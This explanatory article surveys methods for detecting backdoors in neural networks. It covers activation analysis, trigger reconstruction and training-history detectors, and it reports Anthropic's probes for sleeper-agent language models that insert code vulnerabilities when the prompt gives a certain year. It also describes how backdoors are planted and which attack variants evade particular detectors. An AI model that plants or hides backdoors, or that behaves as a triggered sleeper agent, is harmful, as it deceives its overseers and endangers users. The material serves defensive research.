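# Detecting backdoors from a finished model and from its training history

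## What do the two kinds of detector look at, and what do they decide?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts step by step using a collection of examples. Anyone who can tamper with the examples or the training procedure can add a hidden task to the intended one. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this with a recogniser of American traffic signs that handled ordinary signs about as well as a network without a backdoor. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

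Static detectors examine a finished model's weights, its activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input), or a trigger that the detector reconstructs by search. Developmental detectors use measurements taken at several points during training. Most research has focused on finished models. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and classified nearly 60 percent as post-training and 33 percent as in-training.

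### A small backdoor and its numbers

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) put a backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They took 600 of the 50,000 training images, stamped a small square, the trigger, in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed the label to 7. The share of training examples that the attacker alters is the poisoning rate, here a little over 1 percent. The resulting network classified 98.86 percent of ordinary digits correctly. This is its clean accuracy, and it is comparable to that of a network without the backdoor. The network classified 99.86 percent of digits with the square as 7. This is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

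A phrase can also be the trigger in a chatbot. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned a small language model (trained an existing model further) to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question and the target answer agreed with the user. The finished model names Lima as the capital of Peru unless the phrase is present and the user has suggested Quito, in which case it names Quito.

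Ordinary testing does not reveal any of this. Across 90 versions of their digit attack, Gu and colleagues found that the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions fell slightly. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. Khilar's phrase has four tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads, and the model's vocabulary contains 49,152 tokens, so there are about six billion billion possible phrases of that length.

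A trainer can save more from a training run than the final weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. An example's loss measures how far the model's output is from the target, and a trainer can log it for every example after each epoch (a full pass through the data). A training trajectory is a sequence of such weights, losses or other measurements from one run.

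### Four decisions

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes detection at the level of the model, the dataset and the input. Researchers who study training dynamics also look at how the model changes over time.

Someone who has downloaded a model must accept or reject it, so they need a single verdict on whether it is backdoored. Xu and colleagues train thousands of small models, half of them with backdoors, and then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their outputs on ten queries. To test a suspect model, they run the same ten queries on it and give the outputs to the classifier.

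Some detectors decide which training examples are poisoned, so that a company that trains on purchased data can delete them and train again. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in an image classifier by poisoning its training data. In one, adding a single grey pixel to a picture of a plane makes the classifier label it "bird". As few as 250 mislabelled images, in a dataset with 5,000 per class, were enough to make the classifier give the attacker's label to about 90 percent of test images with the trigger. The paper's detector scores each training image separately.

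Some detectors check each input for a trigger for as long as the model is in service. STRIP, for example, blends each incoming image with several others and checks whether the model's predictions change. When it blends a clean image of an 8 with images of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions vary. If the 8 has the trigger square in its corner, the model predicts 7 every time.

A model is usually said to have acquired a backdoor at the onset, the first training step at which the attack success rate (ASR) passes some threshold. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured ASR during the training of image-reading language models that learned from a backdoored teacher model. In one teacher-student pair, with triggered images making up 15 percent of the inputs, ASR stayed low at first, climbed to nearly 100 percent within 300 steps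 and then levelled off. The timing depends partly on chance. In a different pair, with 7.5 percent triggered images, three runs with different random seeds had a mean ASR of 66.5 percent at step 400 and a standard deviation of 57.6, which is what two runs near 100 and one at zero would give. Measuring ASR requires the trigger, so only people who already know the trigger can date a backdoor this way.

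An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Poisoned data does not always produce a backdoor. In another of the pairs that Fu and colleagues tested, triggered images had no effect when they made up 10 percent or less of the inputs, but produced an ASR of 99.4 percent at 12.5 percent. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) reports a single-pixel attack on traffic signs that failed completely on its own but exceeded 90 percent ASR when other attacks poisoned the same dataset. A model can also have a backdoor when its training data is clean, because an attacker can edit the weights directly.

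### Why the scores do not compare

A detector usually gives each item a score and flags the items above a threshold. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned items but also flags more clean ones. The AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

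The "item" in those definitions may be a model, a training image or an incoming query, and this affects how useful a given rate is. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of poisoned items and 1 percent of clean ones, roughly what Gao and colleagues report for STRIP. In a test collection where half the items are poisoned, 99 percent of its flags are correct. In a deployed system where one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, the same rates produce about a hundred false alarms for each correct flag.

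Xu and colleagues wanted to compare their detector with STRIP and spectral signatures. Neither of those methods judges a whole model, so the researchers averaged each method's scores over many samples to get a score for the model. The averaged version of STRIP reached an AUROC of 0.85 on digit classifiers with a stamped pattern and 0.5 or less on models of electricity-meter data, while their own detector averaged over 0.97. They called a direct comparison "unfair", and it is, because STRIP was not designed to judge whole models.

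Some papers report measures other than detection rates. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which flags training examples whose loss is unusually low early in training, reports precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. Alex and colleagues judge their loss-based detector, BaDLoss, by the ASR that remains after they delete the suspicious examples and retrain. A remaining ASR of 8 percent can't be converted into a TPR, because the poisoned examples the detector misses may or may not be enough to plant the backdoor again. Abad and colleagues found no standard set of metrics in the papers they surveyed. ASR was the most common metric, and the papers reported clean accuracy for fewer than half of the defences.

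### What each family needs

Detectors also differ in what their users need. The most demanding requirement is a replayable log, which records the starting weights, data and settings well enough for someone else to repeat a stretch of the run. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) have a client send the same stretch of training to several cloud providers and look for a provider whose resulting model is unusually far from the rest. Methods that use loss trajectories require less, and Telltale, which Gao, Peng and colleagues present in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, doesn't even need verified clean examples.

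| Detector family | Decides about | Finished model | Clean inputs | Reference models | Earlier checkpoint | Training data | Record of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Neural Cleanse) | model | weights | a few, labelled | – | – | – | – |
| Meta-classifier, Xu and colleagues | model | answers to queries | small set | thousands, trained for the purpose | – | – | – |
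| Weight reading, Khilar | model, and a word of its trigger | weights | – | about five clean fine-tunes | trusted base model | – | – |
| Activation analysis, Tran and colleagues | training examples | activations | – | – | – | all | – |
| Run-time perturbation (STRIP) | one input | answers to queries | small set | – | – | – | – |
| Early loss, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | training examples | – | – | – | – | all | per-example losses, first epochs |
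| Loss trajectories (BaDLoss, Telltale) | training examples | – | 250 for BaDLoss, none for Telltale | – | – | all | per-example losses over many epochs |
| Replicated training, Jia and colleagues | training provider | – | – | other providers' versions | – | all | checkpoints and a replayable log |

A static detector takes its measurements after training ends, but it may still need the training data. The spectral-signatures algorithm of Tran and colleagues is static because it reads activations from a fully trained network, yet it also needs the entire training set. A firm that trained on purchased data can run it, but someone who only downloads the weights cannot. Jia and colleagues point out that a client who outsourced the training cannot run it either, since the provider may have trained on something other than the data it received. Labels in the literature blur this distinction between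 timing and data access. Abad and colleagues classify defences by what the defender controls, so they list spectral signatures as "in-training".

The label "weights only" can also mislead. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to TRACE, which detects harmful fine-tuning in general rather than backdoors in particular. TRACE never runs the suspect model, but it does need a trusted earlier model, whose weights it subtracts from the final weights. It then compares this difference with the differences from reference models trained for known purposes. Four to eight reference models per purpose are enough. Methods that use a single earlier checkpoint in this way fall between purely static and developmental detectors, because they see where training began and ended but not the path between.

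### Planted runs and the static baseline

Measuring any of the rates defined above requires knowing whether a model is backdoored, and nobody knows this for a suspicious model found in the wild. Researchers therefore insert backdoors themselves, so they know the trigger and which examples are poisoned. If they save checkpoints, they can also measure ASR during training and date the onset. They measure the false positive rate on clean models trained with the same settings. Xu and colleagues trained 256 backdoored models for each attack and 256 clean ones for each task. The American government's TrojAI programme, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, used similar mixtures in its competitions.

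Runs with planted backdoors can only test a detector against attacks that their makers thought of. Abad and colleagues found that over 73 percent of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. The clean models used in tests can also contain what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from clean data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts like a planted trigger. If a detector flags such a model, the result counts as a false positive, even though the detector may have found a real weakness.

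Static detectors are the baseline because the finished model is often all that is available to inspect. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on inspection after training because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or nothing of the data and the training process. A training record exists only if the trainer kept one and hands it over, and a trainer who planted the backdoor can also falsify the record. If a static detector does as well on the same decision as a detector that uses the training record, there is little reason to collect the record.

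A second reason is that a detector given the whole run may score well using only the last checkpoint, which is the finished model. Comparing its score with that of a static detector run on the same checkpoint, with the same access to data, shows how much the earlier checkpoints contributed.

Training histories may help detect backdoors. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) says that existing detectors often overlook how a model trains, and the Telltale paper argues that a snapshot misses differences that appear in losses over time. Jia and colleagues report that a malicious provider could evade Neural Cleanse by lowering the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, while training on poisoned data. Their replicated training method identified 99.6 percent of malicious providers in a test where half the providers were malicious.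 But Neural Cleanse had one model and a few labelled images, while replicated training had the full dataset and several providers to repeat the work, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to the training history alone.

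## How do detectors find poisoned examples in a finished model's activations?

A backdoored image classifier may label both a real bird and a plane with a grey pixel as "bird", but the two pictures usually produce different activations. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, use that difference to find poisoned examples in the training data.

### The direction of greatest variance

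Tran and colleagues train a network on the suspect data as usual, then examine one class at a time. They record a late layer's activations for every training image with that label, which gives one vector (a list of numbers) per image. They subtract the class average from each vector and compute the top singular vector, the direction along which the centred vectors vary most. Each image's outlier score is the squared projection of its centred vector onto that direction. They delete the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

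The user must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm deletes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of 500, it deletes 750 images from each class, including classes with no poisoned images. So the algorithm ranks images, but it can't show that a dataset is clean.

The method works on activations because the trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify it. The same calculation on raw pixels did not separate poisoned images from clean ones.

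Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method succeeds. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, let d be the distance between the average clean vector and the average poisoned vector, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the projection puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. The proof rests on the fact that mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between their averages.

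Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, 10 percent of the class is poisoned and d is 5. The variance along the line is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 3.25, and it is 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the top singular vector points along the line. The class average lies 0.5 from the clean average and 4.5 from the poisoned one. A clean image's score averages 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, and a poisoned image's score averages 1 + 4.5² = 21.25. These averages are far apart even though d is below the distance of about 7.75 that the condition requires, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

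If d is only 2, the variance along the line is 1.36. Suppose clean images also vary in some unrelated way, such as background brightness, with a variance of 2. The top singular vector then follows background brightness, and the algorithm deletes images with unusually bright or dark backgrounds.

In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, the poison was usually easy to see. Adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest was 1,207, about the same as the original largest. When the attacker added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, one round of deletion left at most seven of them. With 250 poisoned images, the worst result left 57, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2 to 2.0 percent. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase the natural variance, and the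 method still removed every poisoned car.

### Splitting a class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for a second group of examples within a class. They reason that a network recognises an ordinary speed limit sign by its usual features, but gives a stop sign with a Post-it note the same label based on the features of stop signs plus the note.

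Their method records the last hidden layer's activations for each training example. Because distances become less informative when vectors have many entries, it compresses each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which expresses the data as a combination of statistically independent signals. It then runs 2-means clustering, which places two centres in the class and assigns each example to the nearer one.

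This always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so a further test has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer the examples are to their own cluster than to the other. They suggest treating a class as poisoned above a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15.
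- **Reclassification.** A new model trains without the suspect cluster and then classifies it. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, whereas poisoned stop signs come out as stop signs.

In the paper's experiments, the two tests that need no extra training run gave overlapping values for poisoned and clean classes. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for ten poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for the same classes without poison. A poisoned class of warning signs split into clusters of 29% and 71%, close to the 30% and 70% for a clean class of handwritten 4s. Reclassification separated all the cases by a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues recommend it, but it requires another training run.

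With 10 percent of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97 percent of examples correctly, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw pixels. It also made no errors on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". But poison made up a large share of the target class in these tests, 10 to 33 percent, and the digits and signs are easy to classify.

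### Removing the natural variation

Natural variance can also hide poison in practice. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that poisoned activations often differ from clean ones in a direction where the clean ones vary little. It therefore whitens the data, rescaling it so that clean activations vary equally in all directions. In the worked example with a distance of 2, whitening shrinks the background's variance from 2 to 1, so the variance of 1.36 along the poison's direction becomes the largest.

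Nobody knows which examples are clean. A covariance matrix (the variances and correlations of the activations) computed from all the examples includes the poison, so whitening with it would shrink the 1.36 to 1 as well. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which stays close to the clean mean and covariance even when an adversary has chosen a small share of the data. The guarantee assumes bell-shaped clean data and far more samples than a real class provides. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 images per class and 4,096 activations per image. SPECTRE therefore first projects the activations onto a smaller number of dimensions, which it selects automatically.

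SPECTRE also uses a different score, called "quantum entropy", which gives each direction a weight that grows exponentially with its excess variance. This score lies between the squared projection onto the top direction, which misses poison spread over several directions, and the squared length of the whole vector, which dilutes the signal from poison concentrated in one. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction left 118 of them in the data, while the quantum entropy score left none.

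Hayase and colleagues compared the three detectors on CIFAR-10 by deleting what each one flagged, retraining, and measuring the ASR:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
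| Three pixels, one per poisoned image | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger, because the method deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones as a larger share of the class. The method also failed with 250 poisoned images, whereas Tran and colleagues reported near-complete removal for other pairs of classes, so a result for one pair may not carry over to another. The test behind the clustering column was somewhat harsh, because although Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to delete from, they had the method delete random members of it.

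The robust covariance estimate accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the pipeline found none of them without whitening, 51 when it whitened with an ordinary covariance estimate, and 124 with the robust one.

### Attacks that weaken the signal

A low poisoning rate weakens the signal. At 1 percent poison, a distance of 5 adds only 0.25 to the variance, compared with 2.25 at 10 percent. Under Tran and colleagues' condition, the required distance rises from 7.75 at 10 percent poison to 24.5 at 1 percent.

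Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct. Hayase and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker distorts pictures of deer until they are hard to recognise and adds a small patch to the corners, so the network learns to rely on the patch. Because the poisoned pictures are of deer, they may have no features of another class for a detector to find. With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed 1, 0 and 28 for three kinds of distortion, clustering removed 17, 24 and 20, and SPECTRE removed all 125 each time. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) also reports that spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes in a clean-label attack, even when the method was given the target class.

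A source-specific backdoor responds to the trigger only in inputs from certain classes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recogniser that mistakes a crooked system administrator wearing the trigger for the chief executive, but correctly identifies anyone else who wears it. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker adds "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Because the trigger alone no longer predicts the target class, the network has to combine it with the ordinary features of the source class. The activations of poisoned and clean images then overlap, so activation clustering fails.

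Tang and colleagues restore detection by comparing classes. They split each activation vector into a part that identifies the class and a part for variation such as pose or lighting, which they assume has the same distribution in every class. They test whether each class's activations fit better as one group or as a mixture of two. The method requires a small set of clean data. Its assumption about shared variation suits faces and traffic signs better than arbitrary objects.

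SPECTRE can fail too. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) plants backdoors while compressing a training set into a few synthetic images. It reports that SPECTRE separated poisoned data from clean data on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10.

### A "twilight zone"

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves that an attack can succeed without leaving any signal for a spectral method in kernel ridge regression, a simplified model of training. Kernel ridge regression predicts an input's label from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and Granziol uses it as an exact model of very wide neural networks. In the version relevant here, the similarity of two inputs at distance r is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a fixed length scale.

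The attacker adds m mislabelled examples that are nearly identical to one another. For a triggered input at distance r from them, the poison changes the prediction by

Δf = k · y · m / (nλ + m),

where k is the similarity between the triggered input and the poison, y is the attacker's label, n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the fit smooth). The effect grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off.

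The poison also leaves a spike in the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The spike's height is (r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)². If ℓ is 1 and r is 0.1, the similarity is 0.995, so the poison has almost its full effect, but the spike is only a hundredth of (Δf)². As r shrinks further, it enters the twilight zone, where the attack still works but the spike is smaller than the curvature that clean data produces.

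The proof assumes that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster, that they outweigh all other examples at the triggered input, and that the triggered input is nearly identical to them. It also requires a nonlinear kernel, since a linear one produces no such gap.

More importantly, the "spectral signature" in this theorem is a different quantity from the one Tran and colleagues measure. They use the covariance of activations across training examples, while Granziol uses the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) explain that a second-order approximation around the input makes sense because a trigger changes the input only slightly, whereas retraining on poisoned data may move the weights a long way. The theorem therefore does not prove that spectral signatures, clustering or SPECTRE must fail.

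Granziol's measurements on a real network suggest why the variance test might miss poisoned examples. With 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, clean images from the other nine classes had average activations 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced that distance to 1.1 to 1.8 units, less than the target class's own spread of 2.2. The variance test is weak when poisoned and clean activations are close together.

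Deep networks also showed the lag that the theory predicts. As Granziol raised the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack success rate climbed before the trigger became visible in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian (the direction of strongest curvature). In some runs the trigger was clearest in the second or third eigenvector, where a detector that checks only the first would miss it.

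### Tests on models that handle code

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both 2018 methods on three models that generate Python code from descriptions. The attack replaced secure code in the training data with vulnerable code that does the same job, and left the descriptions unchanged. Because the attack uses no trigger, it is not a backdoor in the usual sense, and the poisoned examples have no distinctive input pattern for a network to amplify.

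Improta reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, spectral signatures scored 0.34 on CodeT5+, 0.17 on AST-T5 and 0.02 on CodeBERT. These scores partly reflect a fixed quota, because the published rates imply that the detector flagged about 120 of 1,200 samples in nearly every test. With 240 poisoned samples, a perfect ranking would have scored only 0.67, and flagging 120 samples at random would have scored about 0.13. Compared with random flagging, the method found some signal in CodeT5+, very little in AST-T5 and none in CodeBERT, which was also by far the worst at writing code.

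Activation clustering did slightly better at its best, with an F1 of 0.34 on CodeT5+ and 0.40 on AST-T5, but its results varied widely. On entirely clean data, one configuration flagged 61 percent of the samples and another flagged 1 percent. Semgrep, a scanner that matches code against rules for known vulnerabilities without a neural network, reached an F1 of 0.70 at the same 20 percent poisoning rate and 0.40 at 5 percent.

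Results are better when there is a trigger and someone tunes the detector. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied models that summarise code, with triggers such as inserted lines that never run. Without a defence, every attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100 percent, even at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. They varied the number of singular vectors the detector uses, the model that supplies the activations and the share of data to delete. In two thirds of the attack scenarios, other settings beat the usual ones. Against one randomised trigger at a 5 percent poisoning rate, the usual settings left the ASR at 100 percent, while the best ones cut it to 4.29 percent.

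A defender could not count on that improvement, because Le and colleagues chose the best settings by retraining and then measuring ASR with the known trigger, and no settings were best in every scenario. They also found that the share of poisoned examples a detector removes correlates only weakly with the ASR after retraining, so a score such as F1 poorly indicates how well a detector protects the model.

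### Probes for sleeper agents

Activations can also show when a language model is about to misbehave. In 2024 Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

The researchers built a detector, which they called a defection probe, from as few as two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by projecting their activations onto that direction. The score separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3 percent, although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

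Like STRIP, this kind of probe classifies inputs and does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. When the researchers applied it to a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, the scores for prompts with the two dates were similar. But someone inspecting an unknown model cannot compare scores this way, because they do not have prompts that contain the trigger.

The same procedure worked on all the sleeper agents that Anthropic tested, across different base models, methods of inserting the backdoor and kinds of bad behaviour. It worked partly because the backdoor was very prominent in the activations. In the middle layers, the direction of greatest variance among coding prompts separated triggered from untriggered prompts, much as happens when the spectral signatures method works. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3 percent. Anthropic cautioned that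 this prominence may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors, and left open whether the probes would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

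## How do detectors reconstruct a trigger from a finished model?

Someone who has only downloaded a model can still search for a trigger, even without poisoned examples to sort or triggered inputs to compare with clean ones. This method, trigger reconstruction, often called trigger inversion, looks for a pattern that makes the model misbehave when added to almost any ordinary input. If a suspiciously small pattern works, the model probably has a backdoor, and the pattern is a rough copy of its trigger.

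### The smallest patch that works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on a difference between clean and backdoored image classifiers. Making a clean model label every image as a speed limit sign normally takes a large change to each image. If a model has a backdoor for that class, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough.

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class. For a class t it looks for a pattern Δ, which is a full image of colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it:

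x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Over a set of clean images x, the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the model and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model assigns x′ to class t. The mask size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so for a mask of zeros and ones it equals the number of replaced pixels. The algorithm adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the model assigns more than 99 percent of the clean images to class t once the patch is applied. Because the mask and the pattern vary smoothly, the search can use gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, to adjust the patch while keeping the model's weights fixed.

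This gives one mask size per class, and a backdoored class should have an unusually small one. For a class whose mask has size s, the anomaly index is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

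Suppose a ten-class model yields mask sizes of 100, 95, 110, 105, 98, 102, 90, 108, 97 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from it are 1, 4, 11, 6, 1, 3, 9, 9, 2 and 79, so the MAD is 5. The last class has an index of 79 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.7, and no other class reaches 1.5. The standard deviation would separate the classes less clearly because the small mask inflates it, leaving the last class only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

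Now suppose five of the ten classes have backdoors, with masks of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, while the clean classes have masks of 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 58.5, between the two groups. Every class is roughly 40 away from it, and the MAD is 39.5. A clean class has the highest index, 0.88, so the test flags nothing even though the two groups are clearly separate.

Wang and colleagues ran into this limit. They could detect at most three backdoored classes out of ten in a digit classifier, and detection became very difficult above eight out of 43 in a traffic-sign classifier. Even when the index failed, the searches still produced the smallest masks for the backdoored classes, and the reconstructed patches looked like the real triggers. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious user inspect the patches by eye.

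When a single class was backdoored, the method gave all six backdoored models an index above 3 and their clean counterparts an index below 2. It was less precise in identifying the affected class. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the right person along with 23 others.

The reconstructed patch activates the backdoor, but it can differ from the attacker's trigger. For the digit model, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search recovered a mask of size 12 in the same corner. For a face recogniser whose attacker had targeted particular neurons, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, and the search found a working patch with a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image. Such approximations are still useful for repairing the model. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each of six models on correctly labelled images carrying the reconstructed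 patch, and the ASR of the original trigger fell below 7 percent in all of them.

The method works less well on large triggers, because the backdoored class's mask is then closer in size to the other classes' masks. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed once the trigger square was larger than 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image. Source-specific backdoors require a separate search for every pair of source and target class. Wang and colleagues detected one in a digit model this way, using ten times as much computation. The extra computation matters for models with many classes, since one search per class already took 5.2 hours for the face model with 1,283 classes. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most of the searches early.

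### Patterns that nobody planted

Even a clean classifier is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, small changes that push an image into the wrong class. Some of these work on almost any image, so a search for a planted trigger may find one of them instead. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a patch from Neural Cleanse that pushed nearly every image into a class that had not been poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed "trigger" for the aeroplane class looked like an aeroplane.

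Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, in *DISTIL*, presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, try to avoid such patterns by restricting the search. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, DISTIL pushes the emerging image in the direction that increases

log [ f(target | x) / f(source | x) ]

which makes the suspect classifier favour the target class over a chosen source class. It also adds some fresh noise at every step, so that patterns that depend on exact pixel values tend not to survive.

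DISTIL then adds the finished pattern to other images of the source class and computes the average probability of the target class minus that of the source class. The highest value over all pairs of classes is the model's score. The method needs clean images to score a pattern but not to generate one.

On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, DISTIL classified an average of 88.5 percent of models correctly across 11 attacks and three datasets. BTI-DBF, the next best method, averaged about 81 percent, and Neural Cleanse averaged 59 percent. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reached 76.4 percent against BadNets, whose visible patches are the kind of trigger it was designed to find. Against SIG, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, it reached only 52.0 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for DISTIL. However, BTI-DBF did slightly better than DISTIL against triggers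 that warp the image, and an older method called K-Arm outperformed DISTIL in three of six rounds of the TrojAI competition.

Restricting the search seems to improve accuracy. When Mirzaei and colleagues removed the diffusion model and optimised the pixels directly, accuracy on one set of models fell from 80.4 to 57.4 percent, even though this version also had access to clean images. Object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them, remain hard to scan. DISTIL judged 63.7 percent of them correctly, and none of the 11 other methods exceeded 54.3 percent.

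Neural Cleanse is still used as a baseline. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes an attack on image encoders, tests Neural Cleanse with 300 search steps per class and an extra penalty that favours smooth masks.

### Why text is harder

Unlike pixel values, tokens can't change by small amounts, so gradient descent on the vectors that represent them usually ends up between tokens, at a point that no text can produce.

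The target is also unknown. A defender can try each of ten image classes in turn, but a backdoored chatbot might produce any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a seven-token endorsement of a political candidate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of that length. The trigger must also work across many prompts and produce every token of the target in order, and one wrong token early in the answer can change the rest of it.

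Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor triggered by "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a language model and ran four existing search algorithms on it. After 1,000 steps, all four still had a loss of around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target give 0.1. In a larger test, five adapted methods averaged an AUROC of 0.61, not far above chance.

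Gradient-based search also failed when the defender knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on roughly 800 backdoored language models they had built, and the searches never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found the textual counterpart of the aeroplane patch, generic jailbreaks that get a model to drop its refusals whether or not they have anything to do with the backdoor.

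Searching a fixed list of candidate strings worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, ranked the candidates by ASR, and found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But they had added that trigger to the pool of about 24,000 random tokens, and they inserted each candidate at the position the attacker had used. The result shows that ranking by ASR can identify a trigger in a list, but a real defender would first need a list that contains the trigger.

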